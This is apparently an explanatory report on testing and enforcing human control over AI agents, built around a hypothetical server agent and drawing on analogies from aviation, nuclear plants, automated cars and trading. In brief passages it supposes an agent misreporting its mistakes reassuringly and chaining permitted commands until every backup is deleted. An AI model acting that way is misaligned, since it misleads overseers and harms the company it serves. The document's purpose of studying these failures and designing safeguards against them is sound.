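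Some shifts should contain no planted fault. Otherwise a supervisor could pass by stopping the agent whenever anything looked odd, which the company would soon tell them not to do in real use. The tester should record these false alarms alongside the successes. Faults also have to be rare. If the agent normally makes one serious mistake a month, or one in about 15,000 tasks, planting ten a day would raise the rate to one in 50 and make the staff far more alert than usual. At most one fault per shift is a reasonable compromise, although 29 trials would then take at least 29 shifts.

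After each shift, the tester could ask the supervisor Cooper and Harper's questions. If the supervisor caught the fault but got nothing else done, the answers would give the company a warning that is missing from the pass rate.

The present staff would almost certainly fail. With the noticing times assumed earlier, they would meet the deadline for about 64% of faults, which is well inside C3. Their chance of 20 successes in a row would be about 1 in 8,000, and they would have about a 90% chance of failing at least once in the first five trials.

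Testing 29 drivers means testing 29 different people, so the result applies to drivers in general. A company with six supervisors can run 29 trials only by testing each of them several times. They will learn from every drill, and the result will apply only to those six people. When two of them leave, the company has to test again.

Even a 90% success rate may be too low. With one serious fault a month, the staff would fail to contain one about every ten months. Car makers can accept that drivers cope badly with brake failure because they build brakes that rarely fail. The company would need similar evidence that the agent rarely makes serious mistakes.

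### What a supervisor cannot see

Most of the driver test carries over to agents: the planted fault, the ordinary operator, the pass mark fixed in advance, and the calculations. The driver's grasp of the situation does not. A driver can see the road, knows what a crash is, and has practised steering and braking for years. The server agent's supervisor sees a list of changes in which a wrong setting may look much like a right one. The agent may also describe its mistake in reassuring terms.

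Manheim and Homewood argue that people often take the supervisor's understanding for granted. The supervisor generally needs to know the system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. Instruments can help, as in their example of a speedometer, which measures speed better than a driver can judge it. Testing supervisors therefore also tests the display, and if everybody misses the same fault, the company should check the display before blaming the staff.

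Experience may not close the gap either. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, and then leave those operators the tasks the designers couldn't automate. The operator has to watch for rare failures, which people do badly after about half an hour without incident, and then take over a process that is already behaving abnormally. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. A better model could therefore make the server agent's supervisors worse. If faults became ten times rarer, a supervisor might go a year without seeing one, and last year's test results would no longer reflect the supervisor's current skills.

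Experiments with AI agents suggest that understanding is a real difficulty for the people supervising them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. This worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution, but people readily trusted plans that only looked plausible. The tasks were short and familiar, so supervisors of more technical work may well find it harder to spot a bad plan.

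Supervisors also change their habits over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may well be a sensible way to supervise, but the logs don't show how many mistakes users missed. Neither study measured how often people correct a serious fault before a deadline, which a certifier would need to know.

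Requiring approval for every action would avoid the need to notice faults afterwards. For the server agent, however, 500 approvals a day at one minute each would take 8 hours 20 minutes, and one minute may not be long enough to understand a change to a server. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made can give an automated process "a veneer of human oversight". To test for this, the tester mixes harmful requests with harmless ones and counts how many of the harmful ones the supervisor approves. The deadline hardly matters, because the agent has to wait for approval.

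### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The most prominent legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of critical infrastructure. The server agent would probably fall outside it unless it played a part of that kind. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

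- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the date from which this would apply to most high-risk systems, and August 2027 for those built into products that already have their own safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

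Article 14 covers supervisors' understanding of the system as well as their ability to intervene. But it doesn't specify what share of supervisors must succeed, which faults they must catch or how long they may take. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act treats oversight as effective without evidence or a clear definition, which leaves standards bodies to work out what would make it meaningful. These bodies could, for example, set figures like those in the car industry's classes. Without such figures, a company whose trained staff had a working stop button could argue that it complied, even if they reached the button too late for a third of the faults.

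## Setting and testing the limits of operation

If a company's supervisors would respond too late to a third of the server agent's faults, the company can restrict the agent to conditions in which they would respond in time, rather than give it up. It can then aim for the verdict "shown controllable within stated limits". Those limits form the operating envelope. Aviation, nuclear power and automated driving each have an established way of defining one.

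### Speed and load

The classic flight envelope is a diagram that plots load factor against airspeed. The load factor n is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 in level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a chapter of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's online textbook, explains what the edges of the diagram mean.

The left edge is a curve, because the speed at which the wing stalls (loses much of its lift) rises with the load:

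stall speed at load n = √n × stall speed in level flight

A hypothetical airliner that stalls at 120 knots in level flight would stall at 170 under a load of 2 and at 190 under a load of 2.5. The top edge is the load that the structure must bear without permanent damage, usually 2.5 for a large airliner. The bottom edge is at −1 for most speeds, and the right edge is the design dive speed, the highest speed the designers made the aircraft strong enough to withstand.

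The curve meets the top edge at 190 knots. Below that speed the wing stalls before the load reaches 2.5, so a sudden full pull on the controls won't overload the structure. Above it, the pilot can pull hard enough to damage the aircraft. Staying below that speed doesn't protect the aircraft from every gust. Each diagram also holds for only one weight. A lighter aircraft stalls at a lower speed, so its curve meets the top edge further to the left.

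Each structural limit has a safety margin. The structure must survive 150% of the limit load, which is a load factor of 3.75 for this airliner. Engineers check this by loading a complete airframe in a rig on the ground. For speed, the European rules in EASA's *CS 25.331 Symmetric manoeuvring conditions* (2016) and the paragraphs after it require a gap between the design cruising speed and the dive speed. A designer can keep the cruising speed at or below 80% of the dive speed, or calculate the gap from a hypothetical upset. In the basic version of that calculation, the aircraft leaves level cruise, descends on a path 7.5 degrees below the original one for 20 seconds, in effect an allowance for a slow crew, and then pulls up. The gap must cover the speed gained, and must also be wide enough for gusts, instrument errors and differences between individual aircraft.

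Pilots of light aircraft get a further margin. According to *Stressing Structure*, a Kitplanes article for people who build their own aircraft, the never-exceed speed is 90% of the dive speed, which is the limit for high-speed tests.

### Widening the envelope in flight

Calculations show where an aircraft should be safe, and test pilots must then confirm this. They fly the aircraft faster and higher in steps while engineers check its behaviour, a process that NASA (2026) calls envelope expansion. The X-59, one of the aircraft in Grauer's study, had made nine flights by late April 2026 and reached about Mach 0.95 and 43,000 feet, according to Lockheed Martin's *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion* (2026). In June it flew at Mach 1.1 and, days later, at Mach 1.4 and 55,030 feet, which NASA (2026) describes as its design speed and altitude. The test plan extended to Mach 1.6 and 60,000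 feet.

One reason for the small steps is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow. Above a certain speed, it grows instead of dying away and can break a wing. At each test speed, engineers measure how quickly vibrations die away (the damping) and estimate the speed at which it will reach zero.

Suppose the damping is 6% at 300 knots, 5% at 320 and 4% at 340. A straight line through these points predicts 3% at 360 and reaches zero at 420, so a flight at 360 looks safe. If the measured damping at 360 is only 1.5%, the aircraft is still safe, but the prediction was wrong. A line through the last two points reaches zero at 372 knots, so another 20-knot step could destroy the aircraft. Without a written prediction, the team might have noted only that the flight at 360 went well.

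NASA engineers developed a tool called the flutterometer. According to Tech Briefs, a magazine that summarises engineering research, it combines a mathematical model with flight data to predict the worst case, and the team uses the prediction to decide how large the next step may be. Another Tech Briefs article recommends relying on this cautious method at low speeds and switching to methods based on measured data near the predicted limit, where those methods should be most accurate.

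The company could widen the server agent's envelope in the same way. If the agent and any fault it caused could reach only 20 servers, the fault could never affect more than the 29 servers that staff can recover. The company could use this first stage to measure how fast faults spread, predict the result for 40 servers, and continue only if the prediction held.

### Nested limits in a nuclear plant

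An American power reactor's licence includes technical specifications, the limits within which the operator must run the plant. The rule on their contents, eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, places several kinds of limit one inside another:

- A *safety limit* protects a physical barrier against the release of radioactivity. If the plant exceeds it, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees.
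- A *limiting safety system setting* is the value at which an automatic device acts. The operator must choose it so that the device corrects the problem before the plant reaches the safety limit.
- A *limiting condition for operation* is the lowest level of equipment performance that safe operation requires, such as a minimum number of working pumps. An operator who can't meet it must shut down or take a permitted remedial action.

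The operator must also test, calibrate and inspect the equipment regularly.

*Changes related to Section 2.0, SAFETY LIMITS (SLs)* (NRC, 2015) gives the pressure limits for the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor. The cooling circuit has a design pressure of 2,485 pounds per square inch (psi) and a safety limit of 2,733.5 psi, exactly 10% higher. Before fuel is loaded, engineers test the parts of the circuit at 125% of the design pressure, or about 3,106 psi, so the safety limit is well below the pressure they have tested. The safety analysis also assumes that six other systems that could lower the pressure, such as the sprays, do nothing, so the margin doesn't depend on these everyday controls working.

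The automatic setting has to lie below the safety limit for two reasons, instrument error and delay:

automatic setting + instrument error + further rise before the device takes effect ≤ safety limit

NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses a standard that requires the allowance for instrument error to cover random errors with 95% probability at 95% confidence. Drift makes this allowance hard to calculate. Suppose a gauge's maker says it may drift by 0.25% of its range in six months, but technicians calibrate it only every two years. If it always drifts in the same direction, the total is 1%. If the drifts in the four six-month periods are independent, the usual way of combining them gives 0.5%. The NRC and the industry have debated which figure to use, and plants that allowed too little for drift have had operating problems.

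According to an anonymous comment on the draft guide, which the NRC published, safety analysts assume the device starts at a given value and takes some time to work. To account for this delay, they compare the safety limit with the most extreme value the plant reaches, rather than the value that triggered the device.

Conditions for operation give the operator a set time to correct a fault, rather than a margin. In an example from the NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse reactors, the operator has 7 days to repair a failed pump. If that time runs out, the reactor must be in hot standby within 6 hours and in cold shutdown within 36. The plant can run with a fault for a while only because the operator has a deadline and knows what to do when it passes.

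### When an automated car leaves its domain

An automated car's envelope is its operational design domain, the conditions under which its makers designed the driving system to function. These can include road type, area, speed range, weather, time of day and traffic. A system might be meant only for motorways in daylight, without heavy rain, at up to 130 km/h.

Some exits from the car's operating domain are predictable, such as the end of the motorway. For these, UN Regulation 157 requires the car to alert the driver early enough that it can still stop by itself before it gets there. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the ten-second wait for the driver to respond, and another 163 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared. It therefore has to alert the driver at least 524 metres before the exit from its domain.

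A sudden downpour comes without such warning. The car can alert the driver only once it detects the rain, so it spends those ten seconds outside its domain. Its designers must therefore make it safe for a short time in conditions they didn't intend it for. They also have to define "heavy rain" as something a sensor can measure. A car with no driver to take over has to reach a safe stop by itself. Sometimes a car can continue its journey after leaving the domain. In heavy traffic, for example, it might switch off automatic lane changes and keep driving in its lane.

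### The parts of an envelope

The operating envelopes of aircraft, reactors and automated cars have the same parts: measurable quantities, margins for error and delay, a way to detect when the system leaves the envelope, and an interior that engineers have tested. The tests cover only selected points, and engineers rely on physics to predict what happens at the rest. An aircraft that is sound at 300 knots and at 320 will almost certainly be sound at 310. An AI agent that handles two tasks correctly may fail at a third that seems to lie between them, so the same number of tests covers less of its envelope.

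The fullest recent proposal for agents comes from Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*. Their agent operational envelope has five parts:

- the actions that the agent may take
- the subjects it may reason about
- safety properties that must always hold
- the regulations that restrict its decisions
- its level of autonomy, from L0, where a person approves every action, to L3, where the agent works alone and reports afterwards.

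One example is an agent that looks for money laundering at a bank. It may flag suspicious transactions, file reports and refer cases to a person, but it may not approve loans. One of its safety properties is that it never tells a customer about a report on them. It operates at level L2, where an agent acts alone within its limits but asks for help when its confidence falls too low.

Tuan and Sanyal derive the tests from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and rules. For each regulation, the procedure produces at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If the regulation contains a number, such as the $10,000 above which American banks must report cash transactions, the procedure adds cases just above and below it. It also tests the agent's business calculations and, for each permitted action,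 tries to trick the agent into misusing that action. An agent that passes at least 95% of its tests is approved, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's consent, and one that passes less than 80% cannot be used. A change to the agent's code, its model or the ontology cancels the certificate.

The evaluation only modestly supports this method. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 scenarios in four ways and checked them against 125 legal requirements from finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. Scenarios from the ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented personas. The ontology-based scenarios' lead over two simpler methods, which gave the language model either no background or extracts from the same ontology, was not statistically significant. The researchers also planted 25 faults in agents and ran the tests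 on them. The ontology's scenarios revealed 40% of the faults, while those from the other methods revealed 48% to 57%.

Tuan and Sanyal would require tests to cover 95% of the applicable rules before issuing a certificate, about twice the coverage their best method achieved. No agent in the study reached the 95% pass mark. Tuan founded the company whose platform they evaluated, and one person designed both the ontology and the checklist. They disclose all this. The advantage over personas also appeared with two other language models.

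Tuan and Sanyal describe two commercial alternatives. Lyzr's A-Sim runs over 20,000 simulations by combining personas with situations. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit enforces policies while an agent runs. The persona method in Tuan and Sanyal's experiment was their own imitation of Lyzr's approach, so the result doesn't show how well A-Sim itself performs.

Compared with a reactor's specifications, the five-part envelope defines what the agent may do well but defines margins poorly. It also relies on measurements that can fail. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal tested an agent that screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The limit was sound, but the agent missed two matches because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

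### An envelope for the server agent

The company can set an alarm for the server agent by following the same steps as a reactor's designers. The recovery limit of 29 servers is based on a doubling time of exactly one minute. If testers know that time only to within 10 seconds, the company should assume 50 seconds, which lowers the limit to 24.

Suppose the company installs a program that compares every server with a list of approved settings every 15 seconds. Staff have 60 seconds to respond to its alarm, and stopping the agent takes another 30 seconds. A fault can then spread for 105 seconds after it reaches the alarm setting, multiplying the number of affected servers by 2^(105/50), or about 4.3. Since 24 divided by 4.3 is about 5.6, the alarm has to sound at 5 servers.

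The other limits support this calculation or cover harm that it leaves out.

| Quantity | Outer limit | Agent pauses at | Measurement | What the margin covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with unapproved settings | 24 | 5 | Comparison with the approved list every 15 seconds | Spread during the response |
| Servers changed by one command | 5 | More than 1 | The command's list of targets | A bad command that skips past the alarm setting |
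| Time from alarm to full stop | 98 seconds | More than 90 seconds | Surprise drills | Slow reactions |
| Servers repaired per minute | At least 18 | Fewer than 20 | Repair drills | Absences and mistakes |
| Connections to outside addresses | None | First attempt, even if blocked | Network log | The time between a blocked attempt and a successful one |
| Tasks per day | 555, the most that testers have tried | 500 | The agent's log | Unusually busy days |

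Operation is safe at the outer limit for stopping or the outer limit for repairing, but not at both. If staff took 98 seconds from alarm to full stop and could repair only 18 servers a minute, the fault would reach about 24 servers, but staff could recover fewer than 22. The values at which the agent pauses are safe even when both are reached at once. Similarly, a flight envelope plots speed and load on one diagram because the safe value of each depends on the other.

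The alarm program itself needs testing, because staff could mistake a broken alarm's silence for a day without faults. Staff could plant a harmless marker on five servers each week and check that the alarm sounds.

### Permitted commands that do harm together

An agent can stay inside this envelope and still do serious damage. Suppose the server agent is allowed to pause a server's backups during an upgrade and to delete backups more than 30 days old. It pauses backups on one server after another, then loses its record of the upgrades and never restarts the backups. Its nightly clean-up keeps deleting old backups, and after about a month none are left. The company permitted every command, and the agent stayed within all six limits. The staff might not notice until a disk fails and they have nothing to restore.

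Nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar problem. In another of the NRC's examples, an operator has 7 days to repair a fault in one safety function, X, and 72 hours for a fault in another, Y. If both are faulty, the operator has 72 hours to restore one. Suppose X fails on day 0 and Y on day 5. The operator restores X on day 6, it fails again on day 7, and the operator restores Y on day 8. The operator has met every deadline, but at least one function has been faulty since day 0, and the plant could continue to run this way indefinitely. The NRC therefore requires a limit on the total time a plant may spend in any such combination of faults.

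A bank customer with $27,000 in cash can deliberately try to avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000, each below the $10,000 threshold. One of Tuan and Sanyal's example rules requires the agent to file a report whenever an amount exceeds the threshold, so the agent would comply without reporting any of the three deposits. American law requires banks to add up a customer's cash deposits over the day and makes it an offence to split them to avoid a report.

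Tuan and Sanyal define an agent as staying within its envelope if each action is permitted and each state satisfies the rules. A harmful sequence of permitted actions therefore counts as a violation only if some rule refers to its result. Tuan and Sanyal also propose a language for rules about what must happen later and a monitor that checks the agent's whole record, so their framework could express limits on sequences if someone anticipated the need for them and wrote them.

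Restricting permissions is the simplest remedy. If the agent can't pause backups, it can't cause this loss, and a technician can confirm the restriction from the configuration. But then the agent also can't do upgrades that require a pause. Finding the dangerous combinations of permissions also takes work. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs, which a team could review, but 1,140 sets of three, and the order and number of uses matter too.

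A limit on effects would instead require every server to have a usable backup less than 24 hours old. It would reveal the problem within a day, whichever commands had caused it, and leave about 29 days before the last old backup disappeared. Aircraft and reactor envelopes mostly work this way, limiting speed and pressure rather than the movements of the operator's hands. A limit on effects is probably the best place to start for an agent whose commands can combine in millions of ways. It fails if nobody thought to measure the effect, or if the effect can't be undone once measured, as with leaked customer records.

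A rule to prevent irreversible harm must apply before the last step. For example, the company could forbid the agent from deleting an old backup until a newer one has passed a test, or from sending anything outside the company after reading customer data. To apply such a rule, the checker needs a record of what the agent has already done. It can still decide one step at a time, updating the record as it goes.

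Deciding what to record and for how long is difficult because a customer can spread deposits over several days, and two agents can each carry out half of a harmful sequence. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that certificates for individual agents don't establish what the agents will do together, and they leave the problem to future work. A company that runs several agents on the same servers therefore needs one envelope for all of them, with shared totals, even if each agent has its own certificate.

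## Enforcing the limits and stopping safely

The server agent's staff often react too slowly to keep it within its operating envelope. In such cases, engineers install a simple device that monitors the complex system and takes over while recovery is still possible. They can verify the simple device thoroughly even when nobody can do the same for the complex system.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard version of this design, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. A main controller, which may be a neural network or a person, does the normal work. A backup controller can do little except keep the system safe, and a decision module switches control between the two. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the decision module and the backup controller in advance.

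The designers first work out which states the backup controller can handle. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, so it is still within its limits, but no brakes can save it. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a can stop in time only if

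v²/(2a) ≤ distance to the wall

A car travelling at 100 miles an hour and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 125 metres to stop. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the backup controller can always keep the system safe. This region may be smaller than the recoverable set, because a better controller might be able to steer around a wall that the backup controller would hit.

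At each step, the decision module predicts the state that the main controller's next action would produce, and applies a rule:

if the predicted state is in the recovery region, carry out the action; otherwise, the backup controller acts

A system that starts in the recovery region never leaves it. Any action the module approves leads to another state in the region, and if the module rejects an action, the backup controller takes over from a state it can handle. This argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so it would hold for an AI model that nobody understands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller.

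The module has to act early because a system keeps moving between checks. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop, and the module checks it every half second. At 26 metres from the wall, the car can still stop. A module that used only the current position would not brake, and at the next check the car would be 16 metres from the wall. A module that also predicts the position at the next check would brake at 26 metres. But if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage, the car travels another 4 metres first and still hits the wall. The designers must shrink the recovery region to allow for this delay and for errors in measuring speed and distance.

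The guarantee depends on how accurate the prediction is. Designers can calculate the recovery region in advance, which makes each check fast, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such checks depend on the accuracy of the earlier analysis and become overcautious if that analysis was restrictive. Alternatively, the module can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step. This works better when the surroundings change, but small errors add up over a long simulation.

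Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup controller in advance. The module approves an action only if it has also checked that there is a safe plan for what to do afterwards. If the backup controller later proposes a plan that fails this check, the system follows the last one that passed. The server agent's company could similarly test a way to undo each change before letting the agent make it.

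Aviation has a standard for these designs, F3269, which the standards body ASTM International first published for unmanned aircraft. It allows for several backup controllers, such as one that avoids the ground and another that keeps the aircraft out of a no-fly zone. The controllers can require different manoeuvres at the same moment. Hobbs and colleagues describe a research system that deals with the most urgent danger first, so it might cross a forbidden boundary to avoid hitting the ground.

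### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

In the best-documented use of this design, the main controller is a person. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns or concentrate so hard on a target that they lose track of their altitude. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics in which flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

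The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in 2014, predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now and compares it with a digital map of the terrain, plus a buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g). It always uses this manoeuvre, so engineers could verify it beforehand. Pilots trusted the system partly because they had learned to do the same.

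In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw this and radioed the student three times to recover. At about the third call, the F-16's automatic recovery system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had noticed the problem in time and given the right order, but relied on an unconscious student to carry it out.

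Hobbs and colleagues list the system's main requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. In 1995, researchers tested what pilots would tolerate by having them dive towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider an intervention a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time.

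Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli business gave the same totals as minimums in December, and that Israel will install the system on its own F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 crashes. The saves are good evidence that it works, particularly where the pilot was unconscious, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the collisions it failed to prevent. The system doesn't act during landing or refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when equipment it depends on has failed.

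### A guard for the server agent

The server agent needs a backup manoeuvre as dependable as the F-16's. The company could build a freeze command that stops the agent and blocks all copying of settings between servers.

Suppose the company turns its alarm program into a guard. The program still checks every 15 seconds, but at five faulty servers it now triggers the freeze itself and completes the block within 5 seconds. Even if the fault doubles every 50 seconds, it reaches at most

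5 × 2^(20/50) ≈ 6.6 servers

before it stops spreading. If staff had to respond to the same alarm and stop the agent themselves, it could reach about 21. After a freeze, the staff can repair the affected servers in half a minute, and it no longer matters much how soon they arrive.

The guard should keep the agent frozen until a person releases it. If the guard let the agent resume as soon as fewer than five servers were faulty, the agent could repeat the mistake. But a freeze delays legitimate changes, including urgent security updates, so the company has the same reason as the F-16's designers to avoid false alarms.

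A guard can also check whether an action would leave the company able to keep operating. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a high-level command would still let a vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A rule that protects each server's last usable backup would work the same way.

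### How often the guard may fail

Refineries and chemical plants have trip systems, which close a valve or cut the power when a measurement passes a limit. IEC 61508, the main international standard for such equipment, defines four safety integrity levels. If a plant needs a trip system at most once a year, the system's level depends on its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it doesn't work when needed. If the plant needs it more often, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures.

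| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A trip system can break without anybody noticing, because it normally does nothing. If hidden failures occur at a rate λ and technicians test the system at intervals of T, a failure lasts on average half an interval before they find it. For a single device,

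probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

If a device has one hidden failure a century and is tested yearly, its probability of failing when needed is 0.005, which is within level 2. If it is tested only every three years, it drops to level 1. Two such devices, either of which can shut down the plant, would reach level 4 with yearly tests if they failed independently. If 5% of failures disable both at once, perhaps because the same technician calibrated them wrongly, the pair reaches only level 3.

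The server agent's guard would be in use far more often. If the agent makes one serious mistake a month, the right-hand column applies, and even level 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in about 11 years. A guard that silently broke once a year would fall far short. With the weekly test using harmless markers, such a guard would be broken about 1% of the time and would miss a serious mistake about once in nine years. Without the test, staff would discover each breakdown only when the guard missed a serious mistake, about once a year.

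These calculations cover random failures, such as a valve that sticks. A programming mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, so a second copy of the program does not protect against it. For software, IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development and testing methods that become stricter at each level.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Long before companies had AI agents, stock traders used software that acts faster than people can follow. In 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest American trading firms, lost more than $460 million in a morning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated and published the sequence of events.

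Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed a new version but missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check. The new version reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 programmers had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and they had not retested Power Peg afterward.

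When the market opened on 1 August, the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server, and the program kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff later tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

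Knight had a suitable limit but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The account where the unwanted shares collected was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. The unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that limit would have acted within about a second.

### Rules for trading algorithms

The SEC had already required such a block in its 2010 market access rule, 15c3-5, which applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The limits on price and size can apply to each order or to orders over a short period, so the rule also covers harm that builds up from small steps. Brokers must review their controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them.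 Knight paid $12 million in 2013 to settle the first case under the rule.

The European Union's rules, which have applied since January 2018, are more detailed. A firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market, then release it with preset caps on the number of instruments, the number and value of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues. It must check that its systems can handle twice the busiest message traffic of the previous six months. While the algorithm is running, the firm must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages, and its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. After a set number of repeated trades, the system must disable the strategy until a staff member turns it back on.

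The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. A regulator can require all this without understanding the algorithm, which makes the rules a promising model for AI agents. But trading is unusually easy to control this way, because every order passes through a few known gateways and its size is easy to state in money. The effect of a server command is harder to measure, since a single line can restart a program or erase a disk.

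The kill function also can't reverse completed trades. It only cancels orders that haven't yet led to trades. If Knight had pressed such a button after 45 minutes, it would have stopped the uncontrolled trading but would still have owned the shares.

### What stopping means for an agent

Hobbs and colleagues note that a car can usually stop somewhere safe, but an ordinary aeroplane has to keep flying and may need to circle. Some AI agents are more like the aeroplane. If the server agent also clears full disks and renews security certificates, switching it off will eventually cause failures. The company then needs a fallback, perhaps a short script that does only these jobs.

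The moment of stopping also matters. Suppose a task takes 3 minutes and leaves a server unusable for 20 seconds in the middle. An immediate stop at a random moment would leave the server broken one time in nine. An orderly stop, which waits for the current change to finish, would avoid this but could take up to 20 seconds longer, nearly all of the 21 seconds the staff have to spare. The company should therefore provide both commands and tell staff when to use each.

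Staff can restore a changed setting or refund a wrongly charged fee, but they can't undo some actions, such as sending a customer an email. The usual remedy is to delay such actions. If every outgoing message waited in a queue for five minutes, staff who noticed a problem after four minutes and took 30 seconds to stop the agent could still delete every message the agent had queued since the problem began. A delay doesn't work for urgent actions, and it only helps if somebody notices the problem while the message is waiting.

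Stopping an agent may also not stop everything it has started, such as a job scheduled for midnight, a computer rented from a cloud provider or a task given to a second agent. The company could keep a register of everything the agent starts and have the stop command stop each item on it. In case the register is incomplete, the company could also give each job a permission that expires after ten minutes unless the agent's control system renews it. Anything the stop command missed would then lose its access within ten minutes.

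### Measuring a stop before use

An assessor can measure four things in an isolated copy of the company's network:

- the time from the stop command until the last process has ended
- the share of processes that end
- the harm left behind, such as unusable servers, deleted backups or messages sent
- the share of damaged servers that staff can restore to working order.

For the server agent, the 30 seconds must run until everything the agent started has ended, including scheduled jobs and work given to other agents. Otherwise the figure might only measure how quickly the agent's display goes blank. If 39 of 40 processes end, 97.5% have stopped, but the stop has largely failed if the remaining process copies settings between servers. The assessor should therefore record what each remaining process can still do.

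Stopping the agent at random times would give a fair estimate of how often a stop leaves damage. But the tester should also stop it at the worst moments, such as halfway through an upgrade or just after it has delegated a task. To measure irreversible harm safely, the tester can direct outgoing messages to a dummy address and count those sent before the stop takes effect.

An attempt to restore many servers can fail even if each one is very likely to come back. At 20 servers a minute, staff need 10 minutes to restore all 200. If each restoration independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all 200 servers come back is only 13%, and the company should expect about two failures. The tester also has to check that the restored servers do their jobs, because a restore command can finish without error and bring back a corrupted backup.

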